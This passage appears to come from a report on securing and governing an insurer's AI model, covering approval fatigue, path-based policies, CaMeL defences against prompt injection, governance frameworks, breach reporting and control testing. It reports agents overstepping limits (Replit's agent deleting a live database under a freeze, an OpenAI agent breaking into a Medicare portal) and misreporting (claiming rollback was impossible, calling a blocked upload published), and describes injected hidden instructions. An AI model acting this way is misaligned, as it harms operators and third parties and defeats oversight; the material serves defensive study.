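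Approving 3,000 refunds a month at two minutes each takes 100 hours, but people tend to spend far less than two minutes on an approval. Yan had people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who judged every action separately spent about 142 seconds on all 18, or eight seconds each, and blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the request. At that pace, the insurer's staff would finish the month's refunds in under seven hours and probably approve many they should have blocked.

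People also become less careful as approval prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

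Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee handling real money. Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

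Setting rules in advance didn't solve this in Yan's experiment. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants who judged every action approved 40 per cent. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that commercial agents' only alternative to asking the user is often an automated reviewer that the user can hardly control.

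The content of the approval prompt makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the contents came from. The researchers had 80 volunteers judge such requests, half of them unsafe, using four versions of the prompt.

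| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two versions could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, first the exact details of the action and then the user's instructions and the log. Even with all this information, people approved roughly a quarter to a third of the unsafe requests.

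The insurer should therefore ask its employees to review only a few refunds and show them more about each. Software can automatically reject a second refund on the same claim. Employees could review only unusual cases, such as a second refund to one customer within a month. If 5 per cent of refunds met that condition, the 150 reviews would take five hours. The screen should show the original payment and any earlier refunds. The approval should cover only that payment and the amount shown, so the assistant can't change either afterwards.

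A model could also flag suspicious calls, but its precision would be low for the same reason as the content filter's. Ge (2026) calculates in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* that if 1 per cent of calls are attacks, only 22.7 per cent of the flags from the best locally run model he tested would be correct. Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

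### Making actions reversible

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. According to his posts, reported by Fortune (2025), the agent deleted his live database anyway. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was evidently an instruction to the model, with no separate control to enforce it.

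The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state, but he recovered the data manually. An operator in his position should check the recovery system directly, because an agent's account of what it has destroyed is also generated text and may be wrong.

In response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback systems and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not alter code. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in a post that LatestLY reproduces that the separation would "prevent this categorically". It should, as long as the agent works only on the development copy. An agent that has to update live data still needs a reliable way to undo its changes.

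The insurer could hold each refund for a day before sending it to the bank. At 100 refunds a day, software could easily compare the waiting payments and cancel duplicates. Customers would get their money a day later, and the delay would achieve nothing unless the insurer ran the comparison.

Email is harder to undo. The insurer can hold a message for ten minutes, but it can't take back a customer's record once a stranger has read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone. The insurer could then let most refunds go ahead after the delay and have its employees focus on emails that contain records.

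### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Suppose a customer is injured in a crash. The assistant is allowed to read her medical report for her claim and to email the garage that is arranging a replacement car. It reads the report, then tells the garage, "She will need an automatic from now on," which discloses information from the report.

Access control checks who is acting and the kind of action, so it permits both the read and the email. A content filter checks the words of the email, which could just as easily express a preference. Neither takes into account that the assistant read a medical report before writing to an outsider.

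Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose "policies on paths" for such cases, where a path is the series of steps an agent takes. Each rule $j$ is a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent's identity, including registered details such as its purpose and owner. $P_i$ is the list of steps it has taken so far, $s^*$ is the step it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is the state of the organisation, such as a record of which agents have read which kinds of data. The result is the probability that the proposed step would violate the rule. The same inputs must give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision.

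Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only $A$ and the type of $s^*$. Instructions to the model don't qualify because they can't stop a step.

One of the paper's example rules applies when an agent is about to send data outside the organisation. It divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data touched so far by the top of the scale. If the insurer rates medical reports 3 out of 4, the email to the garage scores 0.75. Another rule gives a score that rises with the number of steps, which would eventually stop an agent stuck in a loop. A "policy engine" combines the scores:

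$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

If the step rule scores 0.2, then $v = 1 - 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. The engine allows the step, pauses it (to ask an employee, for example) or blocks it, depending on thresholds the organisation sets.

$\Sigma$ matters when a violation involves more than one task. The insurer may cover both drivers in a crash, with a separate agent handling each claim. A rule could stop one driver's agent from requesting the other driver's statement. Catching duplicate refunds also requires $\Sigma$ if they happen in separate conversations, because $P_i$ covers only one conversation.

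Kaptein and colleagues report no experiment. Two of them work at Kyvvu, a company that is building such an engine. The group acknowledges that the engine's scores show how serious a concern is and are not yet true probabilities. If they were, about seven in ten steps with a score of 0.7 would be violations. Checking this would require a large set of agent records in which people have marked the violations, and nobody has one yet.

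The formula for combining scores can also mislead. Ten rules that each score 0.05 give a total of 0.40, which could stop a step that no single rule would stop. The formula also treats the rules as independent, so it counts the same medical report twice if two rules respond to it. The insurer can mostly avoid these problems by using yes-or-no rules, which Kaptein and colleagues expect to be the large majority.

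Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records an agent's steps and traces which files came from which data. They tested two small models on tasks containing text planted to cause unauthorised actions. Without the monitor, an agent running Llama-3.1-8B carried out such actions in 43.3 per cent of 120 runs. When the monitor could block actions, that fell to 5.0 per cent, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120.

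In a separate test of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the monitor detected 69, while a version that kept no running record of those steps detected 16. The monitor relies on complete logs. When some logs were missing and it blocked every action it couldn't evaluate, the agent completed only 76.7 per cent of harmless tasks.

### Tracking where data came from

A rule about earlier steps can be too broad. If the assistant may not email anyone outside the company after reading a customer's record, it can't send that customer the copy she asked for. The insurer can be more precise by tracking which data goes into the email.

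CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks individual values and also keeps outside text from changing the agent's plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains its design. Suppose a logged-in customer asks the assistant to find the total in her garage's email and send her a summary of her claim.

1. A planning model sees her request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the total, looks up her claim and sends the summary to her registered address.
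2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the total.
3. The software that runs the program labels the total as coming from an outside email. Anything computed from the total gets the same label.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the insurer's policy. It might refuse to send any message whose recipient came from an outside email.

If the garage's email contains a hidden order to forward another customer's file, the second model may follow it but cannot send anything, and the program, which is already written, has no step that forwards a file. An attacker could still make the second model return a false total. If the program handles large and small totals differently, the false total could change what it does. A payment based on that total therefore needs a limit.

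CaMeL also makes the agent less flexible. Before seeing any tool results, the planning model has to write the code that handles them, so developers must document each tool's output format in advance. The model can't plan for "do whatever the garage asks", because the plan would depend on the contents of the garage's email. And when the request comes from an unverified email, the planning model has no trusted request to work from.

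According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. But CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its guarantee doesn't hold for systems of several agents. They built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider.

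The first two agents kept to their plans. Then the coordinating agent put the summary, with the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and planned an extra email to the outsider.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits such a request into two parts. One contains instructions, and the software rejects it if any of it depends on a tool's output. The other contains data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. The researchers tested both versions with 949 attacks on each of five models.

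| Attacks that succeeded | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL was less useful for the strongest models in this test than the averages suggest. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it prevented few attacks or none. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered these two models' completion rates by an average of 13.4 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by a further 0.85 points. Across all five models, the corresponding reductions were 21.6 and 3.2 points.

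The case for CaMeL with a strong model therefore depends on attacks that the test didn't include. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero doesn't mean it is immune, since attackers who adapted their methods have beaten every leading model in a large trial. CaMeL protects the plan without relying on a model to recognise an attack, so better wording alone shouldn't defeat that protection.

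Few researchers have tested that directly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that another defence of this general type held up when attackers adapted, with 2.6 per cent of attacks succeeding. The results are preliminary and come from a very small test that didn't include CaMeL. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested existing defences on more realistic tasks, in which an agent has to respond to changes and sometimes follow helpful instructions it finds. Nearly all the defences that had been close to perfect on older tests performed poorly.

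Labels can also spread too far. If the assistant summarises ten emails and one came from a stranger, a cautious system marks the whole summary as untrusted, along with anything based on it. Kim and colleagues list how to relax labels safely as an open problem and note that tracking can slow an agent considerably. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, a narrower approach that tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. For the insurer, those arguments would include the recipient of an email and the payment number on a refund.

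The insurer could get much of CaMeL's protection without a planning model. Most of its requests fall into a few known types, so engineers can write the program for a refund or a change of address once and test it thoroughly. A model would still read the customer's message and fill in the details, but it couldn't add a step. Requests that fit none of the programs could go to an employee.

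## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

The refund service can reject a second refund on a claim, but people have to decide whether the insurer should let an assistant pay refunds at all. They also have to answer for that decision and deal with whatever the controls miss. This work is governance, and standards and laws now cover much of it.

### Decisions that software can't make

Someone needs the authority to stop a launch. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023, makes the decision whether to deploy a separate step. A firm can also approve only some uses. The insurer could let the assistant look up payments for three months while employees issue the refunds. AWS's *Reimagine 2026*, a report based on interviews with 154 executives, recommends a similar approach for agents, according to *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*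 (Markovic, 2026). It recommends that firms start with human approval, give an agent more freedom once it has proved reliable, and be ready to take that freedom back.

The assistant also needs one named owner. Engineers run the filter, finance sets the refund limit and procurement signs the supplier's contract, so when duplicate refunds go out, each department may assume that another is handling them. The owner, perhaps the head of claims, should accept the remaining risk in writing. At its middle setting, the filter misses about 25 harmful requests a month, and the daily cap on refunds still allows a loss of $30,000. An engineer can calculate both figures, but the owner should decide whether they are acceptable. The owner should also review them whenever the insurer changes the model or adds a tool.

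Complaints can identify honest customers whose requests were wrongly flagged, which the filter's log doesn't show. The middle setting wrongly flags 1,990 requests a month. If one in 20 of those customers complained, the insurer would hear from about 100 of them. The employee who answers needs the authority to overturn a refusal and a record of which model, filter and policy were running on the day of the refusal.

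Somebody must also be able to stop the system without first asking permission. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert in June, weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. People stop a system more readily when doing so creates little extra work. If the insurer switched off only the refund tool, employees would have to issue about 100 refunds a day, which would take just over three hours at two minutes each. If it switched off the whole assistant, they would have to handle 3,300 requests a day, which at three minutes each is a full day's work for about 20 people. The insurer should therefore have a separate switch for each tool.

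### Liability for an ordinary wrong answer

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which didn't allow refunds for completed travel. Moffatt flew and applied in time, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

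In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages, for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada denied liability for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal treated this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was more accurate than another.

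The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt's case was unusually clear because he had kept a screenshot. It still shows that the technology may matter little, since the tribunal didn't need to establish how the chatbot worked.

The insurer's 60-day error could lead to a similar claim, depending on when the customer asks. If she asks on day 20, hears that she has 60 days and waits until day 45, she loses a $140 refund by relying on the answer, much as Moffatt did. A customer who first asks on day 45 has already missed the 30-day limit, so the wrong answer costs her nothing and her claim is weaker.

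Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that legal risk rarely comes from obvious violations such as hate speech and often comes from context. They advise legal teams to ask engineers which risks the filters don't cover, what evidence shows that the filters work and what happens when they fail. All three work for a vendor, Luminos.AI, and they underrate the better filters. A grounding check might well have caught Air Canada's error, because the correct rule was one click away. The questions are still useful, and the answers could help in court. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An insurer with records of its checks could offer them as evidence of care, though they might not be enough.

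### What the frameworks require and who enforces them

A firm can take its list of governance tasks from several sources. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard from 2023, and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a detailed list of security controls. Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act is the only law in the table.

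| Framework | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Assign responsibility; identify, measure and manage risks; be able to switch a system off | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator demands it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a management system for AI and keep improving it | Certification bodies, for firms that apply |
| AI Controls Matrix | Put specific controls in place, 247 in the current version | The firm itself, or an outside auditor |
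| Singapore's agentic framework | Limit agents in advance; keep people accountable; test and monitor; inform users | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | Manage risks, keep logs, provide human oversight, report serious incidents | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside body has checked how a firm manages AI. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists roles and responsibilities, reporting of concerns, impact assessment and monitoring among the standard's controls. The controls don't set a maximum error rate, so a certified insurer could run a filter that misses half of all threats if the insurer had a documented process for judging that rate acceptable.

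NIST's framework is also too general for an engineer to choose settings from. NIST is therefore writing "overlays", which select and adapt controls from its security catalogue, SP 800-53, for particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed cases, including LLM assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The insurer needs the one for single agents, but the project is still in development. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline covering only predictive AI in January 2026. It renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

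Singapore's framework gives more help with agents now. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and data before launch, defining when a person must approve an action, and checking that those approvals remain effective. The last recommendation matters because people who see enough approval prompts end up approving most of them.

The EU has passed an amendment postponing its duties for high-risk AI, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

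These duties may never apply to the insurer's assistant. In insurance, the Act's list covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life and health cover. An assistant that answers questions and refunds duplicate payments does neither. If the insurer later used it to set health premiums, the duties would apply from December 2027. The Act separately requires firms to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless that is obvious. The postponement also doesn't affect data protection law, insurance regulation or claims like Moffatt's.

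### Counting the controls on inputs and outputs

The AI Controls Matrix is detailed enough to show how much of a broader framework concerns a model's inputs and outputs. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the titles of all 243 controls in an earlier version. Of these titles, seven (2.9 per cent) refer to inputs, outputs, prompts or guardrails.

| Control | What it covers |
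|---|---|
| Input Validation | Filtering, changing or blocking harmful input |
| Output Validation | Filtering, changing or blocking harmful output |
| Guardrails | Applying guardrails and re-evaluating them as risks and rules change |
| Prompt Differentiation | Helping the model tell instructions from data |
| Input Monitoring | Logging what goes into the model |
| Output Monitoring | Logging what comes out |
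| Output Modification and Special Authorization | Authority to alter outputs |

The current version, 1.1, has 247 controls. At least two of the additions concern other matters (incident records and sensitive data in logs), so the total is probably seven to nine, or 3 to 4 per cent of the controls. Only the two validation controls clearly describe an input/output guardrail. The wording of the Guardrails control in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) doesn't specify what a guardrail is.

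These percentages measure breadth, not importance. The matrix extends an older list of controls for cloud computing, so version 1.0.3 has 21 controls on encryption and keys, 15 on buildings and equipment, and 14 on staff devices. One good output filter may do more for the insurer's customers than all 14 staff-device controls, but a supplier that offers only filters covers a very small part of the matrix.

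The insurer also has to use the right edition of the auditing guidelines. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate editions for firms that use AI services and firms that build applications, and the insurer does both. For agents, auditors following the user edition look for an acceptable-use policy and staff training. Under the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), they instead check that the firm has defined and approved each agent's role, actions and access. If the insurer followed only the user edition, it could pass an audit without writing down what its assistant may do.

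A firm that meets one framework may not meet another. In *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, Bregkou (2026) compares the matrix with other frameworks. Of the matrix's 247 controls, 145 have a full counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001, 50 in the EU AI Act and 18 in NIST's AI risk documents. She explains that the Act and NIST's documents deliberately leave matters such as data centre security to other rules. Her comparison looks for each control's counterpart in the other frameworks, so it doesn't show whether a firm with all 247 controls would meet every duty in the Act.

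### Australia's ten guardrails since 2024

The ten guardrails that Australia published in September 2024 include assigning accountability, managing risk and letting people challenge decisions, as well as testing and record-keeping. The government proposed a similar set that month that would be mandatory for high-risk uses.

In October 2025 the government's National AI Centre condensed the ten into six practices in its *Guidance for AI Adoption*:

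1. Decide who is accountable.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly.
3. Measure and manage risks.
4. Share essential information.
5. Test and monitor.
6. Maintain human control.

These six are the current guidance and are also voluntary. A supplier that advertises compliance with the ten guardrails is using the older edition. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government set aside its proposal for mandatory guardrails and relied mainly on existing laws. It now plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027, and the breach of a government health portal has strengthened the case for it.

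### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, the agent turned to the portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. According to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), it retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

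| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it | 92 |

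OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. That limits the harm, but OpenAI's agent had found an exploitable flaw in the portal, and the company did not warn the operator for 83 days. On 24 July, five weeks after an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the risks of agents. The notice used the Hugging Face attack as its example.

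The delay had two main parts. For up to 54 days, OpenAI had no record of the breach. It found the breach only by reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. The next 29 days were a reporting failure. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, but the company hadn't told the victim. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours would have produced one by 15 August, 26 days sooner.

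The email then went to a public tip-off address that Services Australia checked once a day, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI could also have phoned, and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix includes a control for this sort of problem, which requires a firm to keep its contacts at regulators and law enforcement up to date.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the Medicare breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the incident may have compromised three other government systems. OpenAI was also late to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company confirmed the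 incident only after Reuters had published the story.

It is less clear that OpenAI broke a reporting law. Australia's data breach scheme covers personal information and places the duty to report on the organisation that holds it. If the agent saw no personal information, the scheme probably required no report from anyone. Even if it had seen some, the duty would have fallen mainly on Services Australia, which didn't know about the intrusion. Breach laws are generally written for criminal intruders, who can't be expected to report themselves, so they contain little about a company whose own software breaks in.

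### Governance that exists only on paper

As Koch argues, a firm can satisfy a governance framework without controlling its agent. Writing a document is one of the simplest ways to satisfy these frameworks. In version 1.0.3 of the AI Controls Matrix, 27 of the 243 control titles call for policies and procedures, almost four times the number that concern inputs and outputs.

IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that a government audit found critical deficiencies in how Services Australia handled privacy risks and breach notifications. After large breaches at two Australian companies in 2022, the agency wrote plans for responding when another organisation loses data such as Medicare numbers. The agency has no legal power to make such an organisation share information, according to the plans quoted in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach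 exposure*, so its response depends on that organisation's willingness to cooperate.

Slow procedures can weaken accountability. The AWS report describes firms that use review processes designed for six-month projects. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. Their work then has no owner and no record, so the firm's official list of AI systems is incomplete and makes its oversight look better than it is.

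Defenders of governance can reply that documents give outsiders something to check. The auditors could identify the agency's failings because it had duties they could compare its conduct with, and they recommended a law to close the gap in the agency's powers. Parliament has a dated account of the Medicare breach because officials kept their messages and a senator asked for them. Written rules also determine what the software enforces, since somebody had to decide on one refund per claim before an engineer could program that limit.

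The reply works only where someone outside the project can check the rule, or where software applies it. It is weak for a voluntary framework where a firm assesses its own compliance. The Alliance's scheme offers a self-assessment at Level 1 and an outside audit at Level 2, so a buyer should ask which one a supplier has. A lack of documents also doesn't show that a firm manages AI practically. In a survey of European businesses that AWS commissioned, more than half used AI but only 24 per cent had a documented approach to using it responsibly.

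Slow approval is easier to fix. Markovic describes how Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, sorts projects with a few questions, such as whether a project uses personal data and whether a person must stay involved. The answers determine the project's risk level and set of controls. With a similar scheme, the insurer could take just a day to approve a tool that summarises publicly available policy documents, and spend its review time on the one that pays refunds.

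### The insurer's unreported breach

At 4 p.m. on a Tuesday, an employee finds that the assistant has emailed 300 customers' records to an outside address. She assumes the IT department knows. On Thursday she mentions it to her manager, who wants to be certain before alarming anyone and puts it on the agenda for Monday's security meeting.

By Monday the insurer may have broken several laws. Which ones apply depends on where it holds its licences and where its customers live.

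| Rule | Whom the insurer must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| EU rules for financial firms (DORA) | The financial supervisor | For a major incident, 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |
| New York's cybersecurity rules for financial firms | The state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that a reportable incident has occurred |
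| Australia's prudential standard CPS 234 | The prudential regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware of a material incident |
| Australia's Privacy Act | The privacy regulator and the customers at risk of serious harm | Up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then as soon as practicable |

Under the GDPR, the deadline was probably 4 p.m. on Friday. Regulators generally treat a firm as aware once it is reasonably certain that personal data has leaked, and the employee had the email in front of her. The manager's wish for certainty is understandable but doesn't extend the deadline. The GDPR lets a firm report in stages, so it can give approximate numbers in the first notice and say that it is still investigating. Missing the deadline can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, on top of any penalty for the leak itself.

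The insurer must also tell the 300 customers without undue delay if the leak puts them at high risk, which it probably would if it included medical reports or bank details. If the records were encrypted and the key was safe, the insurer might not have to notify anyone, but it would still have to record the breach and its reasons for not notifying.

The insurer needs a separate rule for leaks at its suppliers. The GDPR requires a company that processes data for the insurer to report a breach to it "without undue delay", which is open to interpretation. The insurer's contract should set a limit in hours, such as 24, and give a phone number that somebody answers at night. In light of the Medicare breach, the contract should also require the supplier to report when one of the supplier's agents gets into the insurer's systems, even if the agent reads no personal data.

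Official figures can't show how often firms leave breaches unreported. The Australian National Audit Office cites 1,113 reported breaches in 2024, up from 893 the year before, but that rise could reflect more breaches, more honest reporting or both.

The employee should call one number as soon as she suspects a leak, even if she caused it, and shouldn't have to work out which law applies. The person who answers decides whether to switch off the assistant's email tool, starts a written record with the time of her call, and has the authority to notify regulators without waiting for a meeting. The Alliance's guidelines also tell auditors to check that a firm regularly tests its breach notification procedures. The insurer could test them by having an employee report an invented leak late one afternoon and timing how long a draft notice takes to reach the person who would send it.

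## Testing the controls together

Staging an invented leak can test the insurer's technical controls as well as its breach procedure. The controls need to be tested together as well as separately, because controls that work alone can fail in combination. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a coding agent that has to upload a status report. A sandbox cut the agent off from the network, so a separate program delivered its uploads to approved addresses. Hidden instructions then told the agent to add a secret to the report. The sandbox still blocked the agent's network access, but the program delivered the secret with the report because the address was approved and its rule didn't restrict what an upload could contain.

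### Staging a forbidden action

In a good test, the insurer attempts something it has forbidden, then looks for the effect in a place where the assistant can't write. To do this harmlessly, the insurer needs two invented customers, a bank account of its own, and a mailbox and a server outside its network.

| Attempt | Evidence that a control stopped it |
|---|---|
| Log in as one invented customer and ask for the other's record | The database's log shows that it returned nothing |
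| Copy a token to another computer and use it there | The database's log shows a refusal |
| Request the same refund twice at the same moment | The bank shows one payment |
| Send an attachment with a hidden order to email out a record | The outside mailbox stays empty |
| Run a script on the insurer's server that contacts the outside server | The outside server receives no connection |

A "denied" entry in the gateway's log doesn't prove that the request was stopped. If the gateway times out on a slow request and logs it as denied, the request may already have reached the bank. The agent's own account is even weaker evidence. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, each time a control blocked the agent's upload, the agent reported that it had published the file.

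An empty mailbox can also be misleading, because the model may have ignored the hidden order, or a spam filter may have removed the attachment, while the control under test did nothing. The insurer should therefore first run the attempt on a test copy with that control switched off. If the record still doesn't arrive, the test can't show that the control works.

Each forbidden attempt also needs a permitted counterpart, such as a customer asking for her own record or a first refund. Without the delivery program, Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox blocked both the theft and the legitimate uploads. A stricter rule on the contents of uploads blocked the secret but also refused harmless reports because of how they marked line breaks.

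### Comparing two sets of records

Staged tests find only the failures that somebody thought to stage. To find others, the insurer can compare the harness's log with a record that the harness doesn't write. If the log lists 3,000 refunds in June and the bank lists 3,004, at least four payments went out without a log entry. The insurer should match individual payments rather than compare totals, because four missing entries and four false ones would leave the totals equal.

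Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a similar comparison for the claim that "a person approves every external email". The example is an invented firm with separate logs for the agent, the mail gateway and the server that issues approvals. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server's log has no approval. If the server's log is complete, that email alone disproves the claim. To prove the claim, an auditor would have to match every email in the gateway's log to an approval and show that no email can leave by another route. If one of the logs is lost, the auditor may have to answer "undecidable" and name the missing record.

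Suppliers often offer signed logs as evidence. A signature can show that nobody altered an entry after the harness wrote it, but the harness can sign a false entry or leave one out. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness omit or invent text in 28 runs, and the log passed its integrity check every time. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

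Dai and colleagues added a second ledger, kept outside the harness, to record what passed between the harness and the model. In one set of tests, comparing this ledger with the harness's record detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. In another set, people who read only the harness's records noticed about a third of the alterations.

The records also have to contain the right details. If the insurer logs "email sent" without the recipient, nobody can tell later whether the message went to a customer. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log holds. In the paper's tests, checking actions beforehand and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so delay is a weak reason to leave them out.

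### Repeating the tests

A new model, tool or firewall rule can break a control that previously worked. NIST's security catalogue includes a control for this, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *CM-4(2)*, under which the organisation verifies after a change that the affected controls still operate as intended.

Some changes happen without the operator's knowledge. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) requested one version of a model and got another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only trace of the switch was a field naming the model that had answered each call. The insurer should log that field and run its five staged attempts every night as well as after its own changes.

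Tests that need a skilled person can be run less often. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lists malicious-user tests and data-leak tests among the specialised assessments and lets each organisation decide how often to run them.

### Fifteen routes and eight placements

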